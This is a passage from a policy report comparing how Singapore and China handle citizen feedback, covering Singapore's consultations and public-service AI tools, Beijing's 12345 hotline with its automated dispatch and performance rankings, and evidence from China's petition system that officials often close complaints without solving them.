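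The same scheme also provides some of the best evidence against a wholly cynical reading. Kanwaljit Soin, a surgeon and founding member of an independent women's group, became a nominated member of Parliament in the early 1990s. In 1995 she introduced a bill on family violence. Parliament defeated it, but the press covered the subject widely, and the government later put many of the bill's principles into the Women's Charter, the main law on marriage and the family. The government was responsive in this case, through a channel that the PAP had designed partly to weaken the opposition.

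Wong told REACH that suggestions made during Forward Singapore had "directly shaped" policy, and he listed guidelines on flexible working, more shared parental leave, a retirement savings package and changes to the programme for gifted pupils. He also said that people often ask for price controls, which the government refuses because it thinks they backfire. It gives households cash, rebates and vouchers instead, and explains why. In Schmidt's terms, giving reasons for a refusal contributes to throughput legitimacy even when the person who asked gets nothing.

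Wong promised more citizens' panels, in which small groups discuss a problem and its trade-offs before making recommendations, and wants REACH to organise conversations between citizens who disagree. These plans partly answer the complaint that consultation keeps people apart. Chan Chun Sing, another minister, has since urged officials to work with Singaporeans and be honest about trade-offs, according to CNA's *Public servants need to shift from doing things ‘for’ Singaporeans* (2026).

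Both accounts can be true, because a government that adopts a popular idea helps citizens and also takes an issue away from its rivals. If Campus.sg is right about the 2001 manifesto, the jobseeker scheme did both. The main disagreement is over who decides which ideas deserve a hearing. Wong said of the panels, "If the ideas are good, we will take them further", and the government judges whether they are good. Rodan sees this as the central problem, since people who want different things from politics need a way to compete for power, not just a place to submit proposals.

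His account is weaker as a prediction. The opposition has not disappeared after forty years of new feedback channels, and it went from two seats in 1984 to ten in 2025. It might have won more without these channels, but nobody can know. New Mandala's reviewer raises the possibility that rival ideologies in the region have now lost their appeal and don't need much suppressing.

### How much work do elections do?

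In the May 2025 general election, the PAP won 87 of 97 seats with 65.6 percent of the vote, up from 61.2 percent in 2020. The Workers' Party won the other ten. Roughly a third of voters chose other parties, which won about a tenth of the seats. Rodan's slides attribute the lack of competition to "systemic obstacles", including how constituency boundaries are drawn and control of the domestic media. No Singaporean official has had to plan for a change of government since independence.

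Elections still seem to influence how closely the government listens. The vote share that so alarmed Lee Kuan Yew in 1984 was almost the same as the PAP's share in 2025, so the party responds to losses that come nowhere near removing it. REACH replaced the Feedback Unit a few months after the party's share fell in 2006. Our Singapore Conversation followed the 2011 election, when the share dropped to 60.1 percent, the lowest since independence, and Forward Singapore came two years after the share fell in 2020. Four cases can't prove that the losses led to the consultations, particularly as new leaders like to launch their own, but they suggest that voters can warn the government without voting it out.

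Elections also put people in Parliament who can demand answers. In February 2026, He Ting Ru of the Workers' Party asked about a finding by the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think tank, that official language may portray citizens as recipients of government generosity instead of stakeholders. The Ministry of Finance agreed that it should do more to recognise citizens' contributions, according to the Workers' Party's *Written Answers to WP's Oral Questions and Written Questions* (2026). An opposition MP can get explanations this way, but the Workers' Party has ten elected members in a chamber of nearly a hundred, so it has little prospect of penalising the government.

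### What the government has told Parliament about AI

Most of the official figures on AI in the public service come from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), in its answers to MPs, many of whom belong to the PAP. In November, MDDI (2025) reported that about 80 percent of Singapore's 150,000 public officers had used Pair Chat, the government's general-purpose chatbot. Officers had also built more than 20,000 chatbots for narrower jobs, such as answering staff questions about human resources or procurement. An AI course had become compulsory for all public officers in October.

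By August of the following year, almost 70 percent of officers were regularly using AI tools to analyse information, prepare drafts and process documents, according to MDDI (2026). The earlier figure of 80 percent is not comparable, because it counted anyone who had ever tried one particular chatbot. The MP had also asked how many agencies had deployed generative AI and how the government measured its benefits and risks. MDDI gave no number, arguing that a simple count would not measure progress meaningfully. It conceded that adoption was uneven and said that agencies assess their own projects.

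In May an MP asked whether frontline staff use AI to write to residents. MDDI (2026) replied that officers remain responsible for the replies they draft, even with AI's help, and that the government tests tools for safety and accuracy before officers use them. Officers may not enter sensitive or classified information into unapproved systems. Their responsibility for replies means more when they have time to read the complaint as well as the draft. MDDI did not say how many replies AI helps to write, how closely officers check them, or whether residents are told, which may affect whether people feel heard.

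In August another MP asked whether anyone analyses digital feedback across the whole government to find recurring problems, and which agency coordinates the work. MDDI (2026) answered that each agency is responsible for analysing the feedback it receives. Agencies can use a shared analytics platform, WOGAA, for comments on their websites and digital services. There are inter-agency processes for problems that involve several agencies, and an office called ServiceSG uses feedback data to help redesign services. MDDI named no single coordinator and did not mention REACH, even though it belongs to the same ministry and calls itself the lead agency for engaging citizens across government. This arrangement suits a complaint about a broken lift, but when someone loses his job and then his flat because of illness, his problem belongs to three agencies, and each may see only its own part.

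The government has been more cautious about agentic AI, and MDDI (2025) warned that its risks could have "cascading consequences". By October 2026 officials were running trials, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026). Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore to create registry for AI agents* describes a planned register of each agent's owner and activities. The government could use such a register to find out who is answerable for an agent, but residents would benefit only if they could find out too. In May, Sylvia Lim of the Workers' Party asked MDDI (2026) how people could hold anyone accountable for agents that deal with the public if no rule requires an agency or company to disclose that it is using one.

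### Prototypes for reading and routing feedback

Several tools in development would process feedback. In January 2026, Open Government Products, a government software team, built a prototype for analysing surveys. Officers told the team that they spent three to five days sorting responses by hand, which left a backlog of unanalysed comments. The prototype classified 200 reports from users of ScamShield, an anti-scam service, in about a minute and finished a trend analysis in about three more. Open Government Products' *Insight* (2026) reports a 99 percent time saving but gives no accuracy rate. This omission matters because some of the 20 officers surveyed already hesitated to use AI whose output they could not check. The team planned a six-to-eight-month pilot with about 100 users.

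Another prototype, GovTech's *Kaki-2o*, came from a government hackathon and lets residents report municipal problems, such as a blocked drain, by voice or text in English, Chinese, Malay or Tamil. Residents can already report these problems through the OneService app, but only 56 percent of those surveyed knew about its digital channels. Kaki-2o asks for missing details, classifies the problem and picks the agency that should handle it. Seven people tested it and took a little over four minutes on average to submit a case. Five gave it four or five stars. It still confused some Malay phrases, and its developers had not yet connected it to the system that handles real cases. If it works, it would help older residents and people who struggle with English, whom text-based apps tend to leave out.

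Echo, a tool from the government's technology agency, GovTech, uses past feedback to test draft announcements. An officer pastes in a draft, and AI personas built from focus-group transcripts react to it. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* describes a test on a S$2 billion scheme to share the cost of raising low wages. A persona of a small-business owner objected to costs and red tape, while a "critical intellectual" asked what would change once the money ran out. GovTech warns that the personas do not represent public opinion and should be used to refine real focus groups, not replace them. It also recognises that the second objection is about the policy, not its wording. An officer could pass that objection to the people who design the scheme, but will be tempted to write a smoother announcement instead. In that case, citizens' past comments would improve the government's messages without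 affecting its decisions.

For now, the documented changes are in how officials read, draft and sort. MDDI's answers don't show whether agencies have changed more policies or solved more problems because of feedback since they adopted AI. Finding out would require tracking what happened to individual complaints made before and after an agency adopted a tool. Faster analysis should help most where officials haven't noticed a problem, such as a confusing form that hundreds of people have mentioned in a survey nobody had time to read. It would have done little for supporters of unemployment benefits, because the government had heard their case for at least a decade and disagreed with it.

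## How did Beijing use automated dispatch to make officials respond?

Beijing already uses software to route residents' complaints, whereas Singapore's tool for routing complaints about blocked drains is still a prototype. Beijing backs the software with deadlines and rankings that affect officials' careers. Residents reach the system through its app or website, or by dialling 12345, China's non-emergency government services number. The city started a "Mayor's Hotline" in 1987 with one line and three operators. By 2024 it had 750 channels and more than 1,700 operators, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Super Intelligent* (2024). In 2020, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline telling local governments across the country to merge their separate service lines into 12345 by the end of 2021 and staff it round the clock.

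Beijing's hotline received 25.8 million requests in 2025. It answered 64 percent directly and sent the other 9.4 million to government offices and state companies, according to the *2025 Annual Data Analysis Report* (Beijing Bureau of Government Services and Data Management, 2026). Many callers wanted help against a business. Online shopping alone accounted for 2.9 million requests, and platform companies, from ticket sellers to ride-hailing apps, for more than a quarter of the total. Another 265,000 requests concerned unauthorised building.

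### Complaints that belonged to nobody

Before 2019, a complaint could circulate for weeks without reaching anyone willing to act on it. Two kinds of office share the work of running a Chinese city. Bureaus (*tiao*) each handle one subject, such as planning or water. Street offices (*kuai*) look after a whole neighbourhood but often lack the legal power to enforce rules. A flooded road or an illegal building concerns both, so each can claim the other is responsible.

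Li, Zeng and Liu (2026), in *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response*, describe a resident who phoned 12345 repeatedly in 2017 about a blocked storm drain. For more than two weeks, the Urban Management Bureau and the local township each insisted that the other was responsible. They cleared the drain only after she posted her story on the social media site Weibo. The following year, the hotline sent complaints about a hole in a main road to an urban management bureau, then the street office, then the traffic police, and nobody repaired the hole for nearly two months.

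Officials had good reasons to pass on doubtful cases. Anyone who accepted one became responsible for it, and one street-level official told Li and colleagues that "the best way was to prove it wasn't your job." Superiors rarely noticed who had passed a case on, and evaluations focused on economic growth and stability.

In January 2019 the city overhauled the hotline in a reform called *jiesu jiban*, or "swift response to public complaints". The year before, the Party committee had run a pilot in which street offices could "blow the whistle" to call in the bureaus. The committee now made complaints a "priority task" and told every district Party secretary and bureau chief that complaint scores would count in their evaluations. A city regulation made the arrangement law in September 2021, including a seven-day deadline for most cases.

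### One building, three offices

Li and colleagues traced a case from June 2019 to show how the reformed system works. Someone was putting up an unauthorised multi-storey building in a narrow alley, where it blocked the light and created a fire risk. A resident reported it through the 12345 app and uploaded photographs, which the system attached to the case file.

Software then picked out the report's keywords for unauthorised construction, zoning and hazard, and marked the case as needing several agencies. Within minutes, the street office and the district's Urban Management Bureau and Planning Bureau received a work order. The software named the street office as the "first contact", so its director had to coordinate the other two, and the seven-day clock started.

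The case also appeared on the performance dashboards of all three offices. If the Planning Bureau was slow to provide the zoning documents, the Urban Management Bureau could not enforce the rules and the street office would miss the deadline, so all three would lose marks. When an office is late, the system automatically alerts district or city leaders.

District leaders go through the scores with bureau and street office heads at weekly accountability meetings. In 2021, Li and colleagues watched a dispute similar to the one over the building in the alley. A street office director put the live dashboard on the main screen and pointed to a case flashing red. In front of the district's leaders, he told a bureau chief that the bureau had held up an inspection report for three days and that "my Three Rates are dropping". Another official said that shaming a bureau this way would have been "unthinkable"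 before the reform. Li and colleagues do not describe a meeting about the building in the alley or report whether anyone pulled it down.

### How the three rates work

An office's monthly score is the average of its response, resolution and satisfaction rates. According to *"Honor List" and "Shame Roll"* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), these rates come from residents. The call centre phones a selection of hotline users and asks whether the office responded, whether it dealt with the problem properly and whether they are satisfied. A township with rates of 100, 83.2 and 80.5 percent, for example, scores 87.9.

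The formula gives a third of the marks for responding, so an office that replied to everyone but solved nothing and satisfied nobody would still score 33. But if the call centre reaches 100 residents and one says the office replied but left the problem unsolved, the office loses a point on resolution and probably another on satisfaction, or two-thirds of a point overall. City-wide resolution and satisfaction rates are now above 97 percent, so offices' scores are probably close together, and a few unhappy residents could push an office a long way down the ranking.

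Scoring several offices on one case removes the reward for passing it on. Under the old system, an office that persuaded another to take a complaint was rid of it. Now the complaint stays on every office's record until somebody solves it, so planning officials gain nothing by arguing that an illegal building is a matter for enforcement. Shared blame can also lead each office to wait for the others to do the work, so Beijing names a coordinator and shows everyone which office is causing the delay. One official said he calls a slow bureau "ten times a day" because it now lowers his own score.

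The scores give residents more influence than they had before, but officials still answer to their superiors. The city's leaders could stop counting residents' answers or base the scores on something else.

### Honour lists and shame rolls

Every month the city ranks its 333 street offices and townships. The city's political leader then announces the results at a meeting that district and local leaders must attend. The ten highest scorers go on an honour list and the ten lowest on a shame roll. The leaders of the bottom ten must explain their problems and how they plan to improve. Officials on the shame roll are less likely to be promoted and may be punished.

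Wei and colleagues tested whether these lists change how offices perform. They used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in performance at the cut-off between offices that only just landed on a list and offices that only just missed it. The two groups should be much alike except that the city's leader named one of them. Checking only whether the bottom ten improved would not have shown the lists' effect, because an office often does better after a terrible month anyway. The data included 3,300 monthly scores from ten months between March 2019 and April 2020.

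Offices placed on the shame roll improved by about 4.4 points more in the following month than they otherwise would have, and by 27 more places in the ranking. The honour list had the opposite effect, with offices that made it doing 36 places worse in the next ranking than those that narrowly missed it, although their scores showed no clear difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that officials on the honour list feel they have done enough. The shame roll worked better on offices that relied more on funding from higher levels of government, which fits the idea that officials were responding to pressure from above.

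This is good evidence that public shaming raises scores, at least for a month. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that astute officials may find ways to raise scores without improving services. They also worry that offices may neglect people who never call. Their estimates depend partly on a statistical assumption about how scores normally recover after a bad month, which they modelled using data from all 333 offices, including those far from the cut-offs.

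### How much did Beijing improve?

To study the reform as a whole, Li and colleagues conducted 42 interviews and spent more than 60 hours observing meetings and call-centre work between 2018 and 2022. They also report large improvements in the city's figures.

| Measure | Before the reform | By the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to resolve a complaint | Over 20 days | Under 5 days |
| Multi-agency complaints resolved through joint handling | 42% (2017) | 78% |
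| Resolution rate | Not reported | 97% |

The resolution rate is the least informative of these because it has no baseline. It is also higher than the official figure for the whole year. The city government's summary of its work in 2022 gives 94 percent, and its hotline report for 2023 gives 95.5 percent. The rate reached 96.7 percent in 2024, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025), and passed 97 percent only in 2025. Li and colleagues may have used the figure for a single month. Beijing's rates cannot be compared directly with the much lower one for the national message board, because they come from the city's own calls to residents.

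Resolution times fell and joint handling rose, which fits what officials said in interviews, and the changes are too large to dismiss. But the figures come from the government whose success they measure, and a change in the mix of complaints could account for part of the improvement. If a hotline attracts many more simple requests, its average resolution time will fall even if it handles complaints about illegal buildings no faster than before.

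The interviews have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues say they had an "embedded perspective", because their institution had links to the reform and officials invited them to observe it. This access let them watch a street director confront a bureau chief, which an outsider would be unlikely to have seen. But all 42 listed interviewees were officials, community workers or hotline staff. The article quotes one delighted resident, who is not on the list. Its comparison with the old system also relies on two notorious failures, and for the building in the alley, Li and colleagues only guess at what would have happened before 2019.

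Beijing introduced automated dispatch, deadlines, call-backs, rankings and career penalties at roughly the same time, and Li and colleagues did not study a comparison city, so they cannot separate the effect of the software from that of Party pressure. They do not claim that software alone made officials respond. In their account, the Party first decided to treat complaints as a test of loyalty, and software made that decision enforceable by making it easy to check on thousands of officials. They expect that a city with the same technology and weaker political control would get superficial compliance. This is plausible, but testing it would require a city that adopted the software without the rankings, or districts that adopted it at different times.

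It is unclear how much of the dispatching was automatic in 2019. Wei and colleagues, who studied the same months and share an author with the later article, write that the call centre "sorts" complaints and sends them on, and do not mention AI. People could plausibly do this work, since the 9.4 million cases the hotline dispatched in 2025 come to about 26,000 a day, or 15 per operator. Clerks would find it much harder to track every deadline and show leaders, at any moment, which offices were late. The software may therefore contribute more to monitoring than to sorting. The best causal evidence available, from the shame roll, concerns political pressure.

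### From single complaints to common problems

The pressure led some offices to act before anyone complained. In June 2019, one district sent teams to inspect air-conditioner drains because it expected the usual summer complaints about noise and dripping water. An official openly said the district wanted fewer calls in July, but the inspections also helped residents who would never have called the hotline.

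The city also looks for problems that need a general solution. Ma Liang, a Peking University professor who wrote about the hotline for the state broadcaster CGTN, cites a shortage of charging points for electric bicycles, which the city took up under its "One Issue per Month" programme. In 2025 the programme covered 13 problems, including social insurance for gig workers, rural water supplies and the conduct of online shops. The 13 problems accounted for 823,000 dispatched cases. Working on such problems comes closer to changing policy than mending one drain does, but the city's annual report counts the complaints on each subject without stating what the government did about them.

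This system cannot resolve some complaints. A street office can get a bureau to inspect a building, but it cannot change a city-wide policy. This limit became obvious in 2022, when the hotline received a surge of complaints about lockdowns.

### The national guideline of 2025

In June 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025) issued a guideline on 12345 hotlines that adopted much of Beijing's approach and tried to curb its side effects. Local governments must keep an up-to-date directory of which office handles which kind of complaint. When responsibility is unclear, hotline managers must bring the offices together to agree on a lead office and supporting ones. The guideline also forbids unrealistic targets and the "one-sided" pursuit of rankings.

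Two of the guideline's rules address the risk of sending cases to the wrong office. Li and colleagues describe the software's assignments as final and treat this as a strength because officials could no longer argue about who was responsible for a case. The guideline requires a procedure for offices to contest an assignment. It also bars hotlines from giving specialised departments' work to street offices and townships. Beijing's districts now seem to follow that principle. Of the 6.7 million cases the hotline sent them in 2025, only about 16 percent went to street offices and townships.

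The guideline also requires hotline staff to direct people to other channels if their case belongs in court or has already entered the petition system. Staff must refer anyone who "maliciously" disrupts the hotline to the police. The guideline does not define malicious disruption, which could worry people who have called many times about the same problem.

### Language models join the hotline

*Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, described the use of large language models in Chinese government as still at an "initial exploratory stage". The 2025 guideline encourages hotlines to use these models, cautiously, to answer questions, fill in forms, call residents back and analyse complaints. It does not list dispatch, but some cities and companies already use language models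 for it.

The published results are impressive but hard to interpret. China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, sells a model that completes and dispatches work orders. *China Unicom* (2025), published by the industry association GSMA, reports that the model's work orders are 90 percent accurate. Liaoning province added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to its hotline and reported that efficiency rose nearly 20 times, with accuracy above 95 percent (*Liaoning's 12345 Hotline System Integrates DeepSeek*, 2025). Neither source explains what counted as accurate or whether residents' problems were solved sooner.

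An official in the city of Luoyang gave *China City News* (2026) a lower figure. Luoyang's models, trained on millions of past work orders, match each complaint to an office and suggest what operators should say. Staff who checked the output found a combined accuracy of just over 80 percent. If Beijing's dispatch had a 20 percent error rate, nearly 1.9 million cases a year would start at the wrong office with the response deadline already running. A model trained on old work orders can also reproduce the habits of the clerks who wrote them, including any habit of sending awkward cases to whichever office objected least.

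Beijing was still planning some of these tools in late 2025. A consultation draft from the city government proposes an AI assistant for hotline operators and automatic analysis of trends and of complaints that many people share. Zhang Xiaojin of Tsinghua University told Zheng (2026) that a considerable number of other cities still do little more than answer calls and pass them on.

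## When does a fast reply replace a real solution?

An office can answer a complaint and close the file without addressing the problem. When this happens often, the completion rate (the share of complaints formally answered and closed) rises while the resolution rate (the share that led to a solution) stays the same. Deadline software measures completion far more easily than resolution. Some of the clearest evidence of the gap comes from China's petition system, which is older and much weaker than the hotlines.

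### An office that can only ask

The Chinese Communist Party set up the petition system (*xinfang*) in 1951, and many people use it as an alternative to the courts. A petition office receives a grievance and passes it to the department responsible, but it cannot order that department to act. Hu, Gong and Zhao (2025), in *Mechanical Responsiveness*, describe the petition office as a weak "coordination department" with no real power to decide anything. One petition official told them that ordinary people nevertheless believe the online version is "omnipotent".

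China's central government asked for an online petition system in 2014 and issued national rules for it in 2022. Hu and colleagues studied a place they call F District, home to 1.12 million people in one of China's largest cities. In 2019 its petition office began testing a "delivery-style" service modelled on food-delivery apps. A resident scans a code and describes the grievance in text, speech or pictures. Software classifies the dispute and forwards it, and petition staff check that the demand is legal and reasonable. Online petitions grew from about 32 percent of all petitions in the district in 2019 to almost 70 percent in 2023.

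Officials must tell the petitioner within seven days how they will resolve the matter, and they face discipline if they miss the deadline. Superiors pay much less attention to what the reply contains. The app gave the petition office a faster way to receive complaints but no new power over the departments that could solve them. Seven days is plenty of time to remove rubbish, but one official pointed out that it is far too short for disputes over a demolition or a new lift in an old building, which she said "even artificial intelligence cannot solve".

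### 861 petitions from one district

Hu and colleagues analysed 861 petitions that F District published on its website. They also interviewed 28 petition officials, 22 petitioners and 14 judicial staff and academics, and read internal documents on how the district grades its officials. By their classification, officials solved the problem in 269 cases, took some action without necessarily solving it in 325, and only replied in 267.

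| Subject of petition | Petitions | Solved | Reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about rules and procedures | 116 | 86% | 5% |
| Environment | 256 | 32% | 21% |
| Infrastructure | 111 | 30% | 35% |
| Education | 49 | 18% | 41% |
| Rights and interests | 169 | 17% | 41% |
| Transport | 116 | 10% | 50% |
| Other, mainly policy suggestions | 44 | 7% | 43% |
| All | 861 | 31% | 31% |

Some replies were absurd. When residents asked the government to dismantle chemical plants that gave off toxic gas, it answered that a rural housing project in one town was on hold and thanked them for their support. People who asked for bus stops were told that officials would treat their petition "as a reference for our work". Officials did inspect the house of a Mr Ruan, whose walls had cracked after a nearby factory moved, but they then rejected his complaint and suggested that he sue. Courts may refuse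 such cases, and people who get a hearing seldom win.

The district reported an annual completion rate of 91 percent, which Hu and colleagues contrast with the 32.4 percent of environmental complaints that officials resolved. These rates have different denominators. The 32.4 percent is 83 of 256 published petitions, but the article does not give the number of cases behind the 91 percent. Comparing figures within the sample is safer. All 861 petitions received a response, and officials solved the problem in 31 percent of them.

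Even the 31 percent figure overstates how often officials solved problems, because about 100 of the 269 solved cases were questions, such as how to get health insurance for a newborn, which an official resolves by answering. Without the questions, officials solved 169 of 745 problems, or 23 percent. (*Mechanical Responsiveness* states in its text that questions were 86 percent of solved cases, but its own figures put the share at 37 percent.)

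The district also chose which petitions to publish. It left out sensitive and personal cases and any closely related to collective action, so disputes over relocation or unfinished housing hardly ever appear. These are among the hardest to settle, which suggests that the resolution rate for all petitions was even lower. But an unsolved petition is not always a failure. No government can build a subway station near everyone who wants one, and some demands had no basis in law. In such cases an official could explain why the request can't be met, which a promise to use the petition as a reference doesn't do.

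"Completion rate is not the same as resolution rate," said Mr Zhang, a petition official. His office solves a problem if the law clearly supports the petitioner. If the law does not, or if there is no money, officials must still reply, but "we can only do it perfunctorily", he said.

People who receive a reply but no solution have a reason to try somebody more senior. Hu and colleagues report that petitions to higher levels of government increased after the app arrived, even though the response rate improved, and they attribute the increase to the petition office's lack of power. This is plausible, but they give no figures for the increase, and the same years included the pandemic, which created many new grievances.

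### Replies written for superiors

Hu and colleagues call it mechanical responsiveness when officials meet every deadline and fill in every form to show their superiors that they are obedient. Iza Ding uses the term performative governance for officials' use of words, gestures and symbols to give citizens an impression of good government without meeting their demands. Yuan Wang and Rongbin Han describe cosmetic responsiveness, in which officials answer everyday, unthreatening complaints both to placate the public and to impress the people who decide on promotions.

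| Term | Main audience | What officials want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Performative governance | Citizens | A good public image |
| Cosmetic responsiveness | Citizens and superiors | A calm public and a better career |
| Mechanical responsiveness | Superiors | To prove obedience and avoid punishment |

The same reply can serve several of these purposes, and Hu and colleagues accept that pleasing the public and pleasing superiors can go together. But the audience affects what would make officials stop giving such replies. An office that performs for citizens gains little once they see through it, while one that works for its superiors can carry on for years with unhappy residents, as long as its numbers look right.

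A rule change gives some support to the view that F District's officials were working for their superiors. The national petition authority used to require them to publish at least 30 percent of each year's petitions online. In 2024 publication stopped counting in their reviews, and the number of published petitions dropped sharply. Officials had always worried that publishing a grievance might encourage other petitioners, and any wish to look open evidently did not outweigh that worry.

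The district petition officials' superiors were pleased with the app. The national petition authority and the main state news outlets publicized it as a model, and in early 2024 the heads of the district office moved to the Party's disciplinary body, which Hu and colleagues count as a promotion.

### How monitoring can produce hollow replies

A simple example with invented numbers shows why closer monitoring can lead officials to close more complaints without fixing the problem. Suppose a tenant reports a leaking roof, and the official responsible can ignore the complaint, send a reply that does nothing, or get the roof repaired. Ignoring the complaint takes no effort, the empty reply takes 5 units of effort, and the repair takes 30. Superiors catch 10 percent of ignored complaints and 20 percent of empty replies, and the penalty for either is equivalent to 50 units of effort.

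| Option | Effort | Expected penalty | Total cost | Total cost if software catches every silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the complaint | 0 | 10% of 50 = 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Close it perfunctorily | 5 | 20% of 50 = 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Solve the problem | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

At first the official ignores the tenant, because that lowers the official's payoff by only 5. Then the city installs software that flags every unanswered complaint. Ignoring the tenant now lowers the payoff by 50, so the official switches to the hollow reply, which lowers it by 15. The completion rate rises from zero to 100 percent, even though the roof still leaks.

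The official will repair the roof only when the effort of writing a hollow reply plus the expected penalty for it exceeds 30. With a penalty of 50, superiors would have to catch more than half of all hollow replies. Alternatively, they could keep detection at 20 percent and raise the penalty above 125. If a program drafts the hollow reply with no effort from the official, superiors would have to catch more than 60 percent at a penalty of 50.

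The new system works better when a problem costs less to solve. If the tenant had reported a pile of rubbish that cost 10 to clear, the official would have ignored it under the old system, when silence cost 5. Under the new one he would clear it, because a hollow reply would cost him more. If solving the problem cost 100, perhaps because three other departments had to agree, he would not do it even if superiors caught every hollow reply. The same software can therefore get rubbish cleared while leaving relocation disputes unresolved. This fits the finding in *Online Political Participation in China* (Cai and Zhou, 2019) that the form of a local government's response depends on how much pressure a complaint creates and how much it would cost to resolve.

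Beijing makes follow-up calls to residents, which makes it riskier to reply to a complaint without solving the problem. In 2024 the city began testing robot callers that ask the same questions, which could let it check many more cases. A call can still miss a repair that won't last. Li and colleagues, who are otherwise impressed by the system, warn that it encourages quick fixes that close a case within the seven-day limit without addressing the cause. They infer this from research on performance targets elsewhere and do not measure how often it happens.

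### The problems that do get fixed

Many complaints are easy to solve, and the case for monitoring is strong for these. *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system* (Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, 2024) follows one through the hotline's records. A man phoned at 10:02 a.m. about rubbish dumped at a factory gate. The township acknowledged the case at 10:11 and inspected the site the next day. Village staff then cleared the rubbish and began checking the area more often. The township also uploaded a recording of its call to the man, in which he says he is satisfied and, five seconds later, that he is very satisfied. In another case, F District cleared rubbish from a riverbank within seven days of a petition.

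Beijing's figures are consistent with this. The head of the city's hotline administration told China Daily that the resolution rate had risen from 53 to 97 percent in six years (Wang, 2024, *Technology-enabled hotline raises citizens' sense of happiness*). The gap between Beijing's rate and F District's 31 percent is weak evidence of which place is better run, because Beijing relies on what residents tell the city, while researchers judged F District's replies themselves. The two channels also attract different cases, since petitions are mostly grievances against government policy and a hotline takes requests of every kind.

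Petitions also appear to influence budgets beyond welfare. Liu, Araral and Wu (2024), in *Policy responsiveness and its administrative organisation in China*, compared online petitions with government spending and concluded that local governments address public demands effectively, especially on the environment. This is compatible with F District's record, since a city may spend more on cleaning its rivers because of petitions while most of the petitioners get no solution that year. Liu and colleagues also found that responsiveness improves when the agency that answers has high political authority, which a petition office lacks.

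Authority and pressure can settle harder cases too. In June 2023 more than 30 building workers went to a street office in F District to complain about unpaid wages. Officials treated the case as a serious collective conflict after finding that the employer owed money to more than 130 people. The police told him that withholding wages was illegal, and judges, mediators and petition staff then held a video meeting at which he agreed to pay within ten days. One worker with the same grievance would have put much less pressure on officials.

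### Responsibility without power

Street offices and neighbourhood communities often have to answer for problems that only a district department can solve. *Engagement without Resolution* (He, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 60 officials in a district of a large eastern city, conducted in 2022 and 2023. Streets and communities there had the main responsibility for more than half of all complaint types, and the digital platform often sent them cases whose details or ownership were unclear, but the district's departments kept the power to enforce most laws.

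Local officials could "blow the whistle" to summon a department, as in Beijing, but the department might send somebody who took a photograph and left. When one community asked the education bureau to deal with an illegal kindergarten, the bureau told the community to do it itself. Another asked for help with enforcement and received a letter ordering it to fix the problem by a deadline. Sometimes one office can easily solve a problem that another cannot. In a labour dispute, community mediators spent most of a day with an employer who ignored them. Staff from the labour department then told him to pay, and he agreed at once.

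Li and colleagues found much better cooperation in Beijing, where every office involved in a case loses marks if the case is not resolved. In the district that He studied, the community lost most of the marks. He admits that junior officials may exaggerate their burdens, and that interviews cannot show how far responsiveness has fallen.

Staff in Beijing are also under heavy pressure. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues draw on interviews with 42 officials there and use the term "accountability costs" for the demands the system places on them. After one street office received a low ranking, district leaders and inspectors interviewed its Party secretary six times in a week. A township official described handling about 600 cases a month, including repeated demands from the same people, each counted as a new case.

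Officials complained most about requests they call unreasonable, such as challenges to school admissions or to the demolition of illegal buildings. They used to be able to dismiss these, but now they have to investigate and write a long report, even if city policy rules out the remedy. A family losing its home would not call its request unreasonable, but under this arrangement a street office does take the blame for a demolition policy made at a higher level.

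Strain also affects how officials treat people. Li and colleagues cite a study of social workers in Beijing (Ouyang, Liu and Zhang, 2025), which found that digital monitoring made them work harder but raised their stress disproportionately and made them less engaged. In F District, Ms Fang, a new member of the petition staff, had to tell one of the unpaid building workers that his money would come in the agreed ten days, not in five. He insulted her and reported her for inaction. Her superiors called her in and later used the case as a warning to the whole office. No one had ever got into that much trouble for a perfunctory reply, and she told Hu and colleagues that she had learned to be "cold and neutral" towards petitioners.

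### The hotline in late 2022

In the autumn of 2022, Beijing's hotline received a surge of complaints about lockdowns, along with calls about getting medical care. Li and colleagues think the surge exposed the system's most serious limitation, because no street office could end a lockdown or create hospital beds.

The scoring rules made matters worse by rewarding speed. A hotline employee told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that by September 2021 a prompt response counted for 40 percent of an office's score on pandemic requests, compared with 20 percent on everyday ones. The caller's satisfaction counted for only 20 percent. If those weights still applied a year later, an office could earn much of its score by replying promptly, even when it had no power to let the caller leave her building.

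Operators were in an even weaker position. During the Shanghai lockdown earlier that year, angry callers overwhelmed the city's 12345 line. Cities often hire private contractors to answer the phones, according to Sixth Tone's *When China's Fix-Everything Hotline Breaks Down*, though many of the callers probably thought they were speaking to the government. The article draws on fieldwork in two northern cities between 2015 and 2017. In one, the contract required the company to answer at least 96 percent of calls. Operators there learned to "let callers hear you smile", but they could not decide how, or even whether, anyone would solve a caller's problem.

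The authorities removed the cause of Beijing's lockdown complaints when they rapidly eased virus controls that December. The need for medical care then grew. Caixin's *Beijing Beefs Up Health Care System to Handle Covid Surge* (2022) reported that the city's fever clinics saw 22,000 patients on a single Sunday, 16 times as many as a week earlier, and that emergency calls surged. The city responded by building more clinics. Decisions of that size are up to city and national leaders, whom the hotline's rankings do not cover.

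## Can a government still learn what people think from what they submit?

A government that relies on complaints learns only about the problems people report. In its records, a tenant who puts up with a cold flat all winter looks the same as one whose radiator works. Governments had this problem long before AI, but AI has added another by making letters so easy to write that a thousand of them no longer prove that a thousand people care.

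### Who complains

New York's 311 line, like China's 12345, takes non-emergency complaints. It logged about 2.15 million service requests in 2016. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, looked for people who had reason to call and didn't. They studied heating and hot water in about 140,000 residential buildings whose owners live elsewhere. They trained a model on violations the city had recorded in earlier winters to estimate which buildings were likely to have problems, based on features such as age, value and boiler type. They then checked whether anyone in each building complained during the winter of 2016–17.

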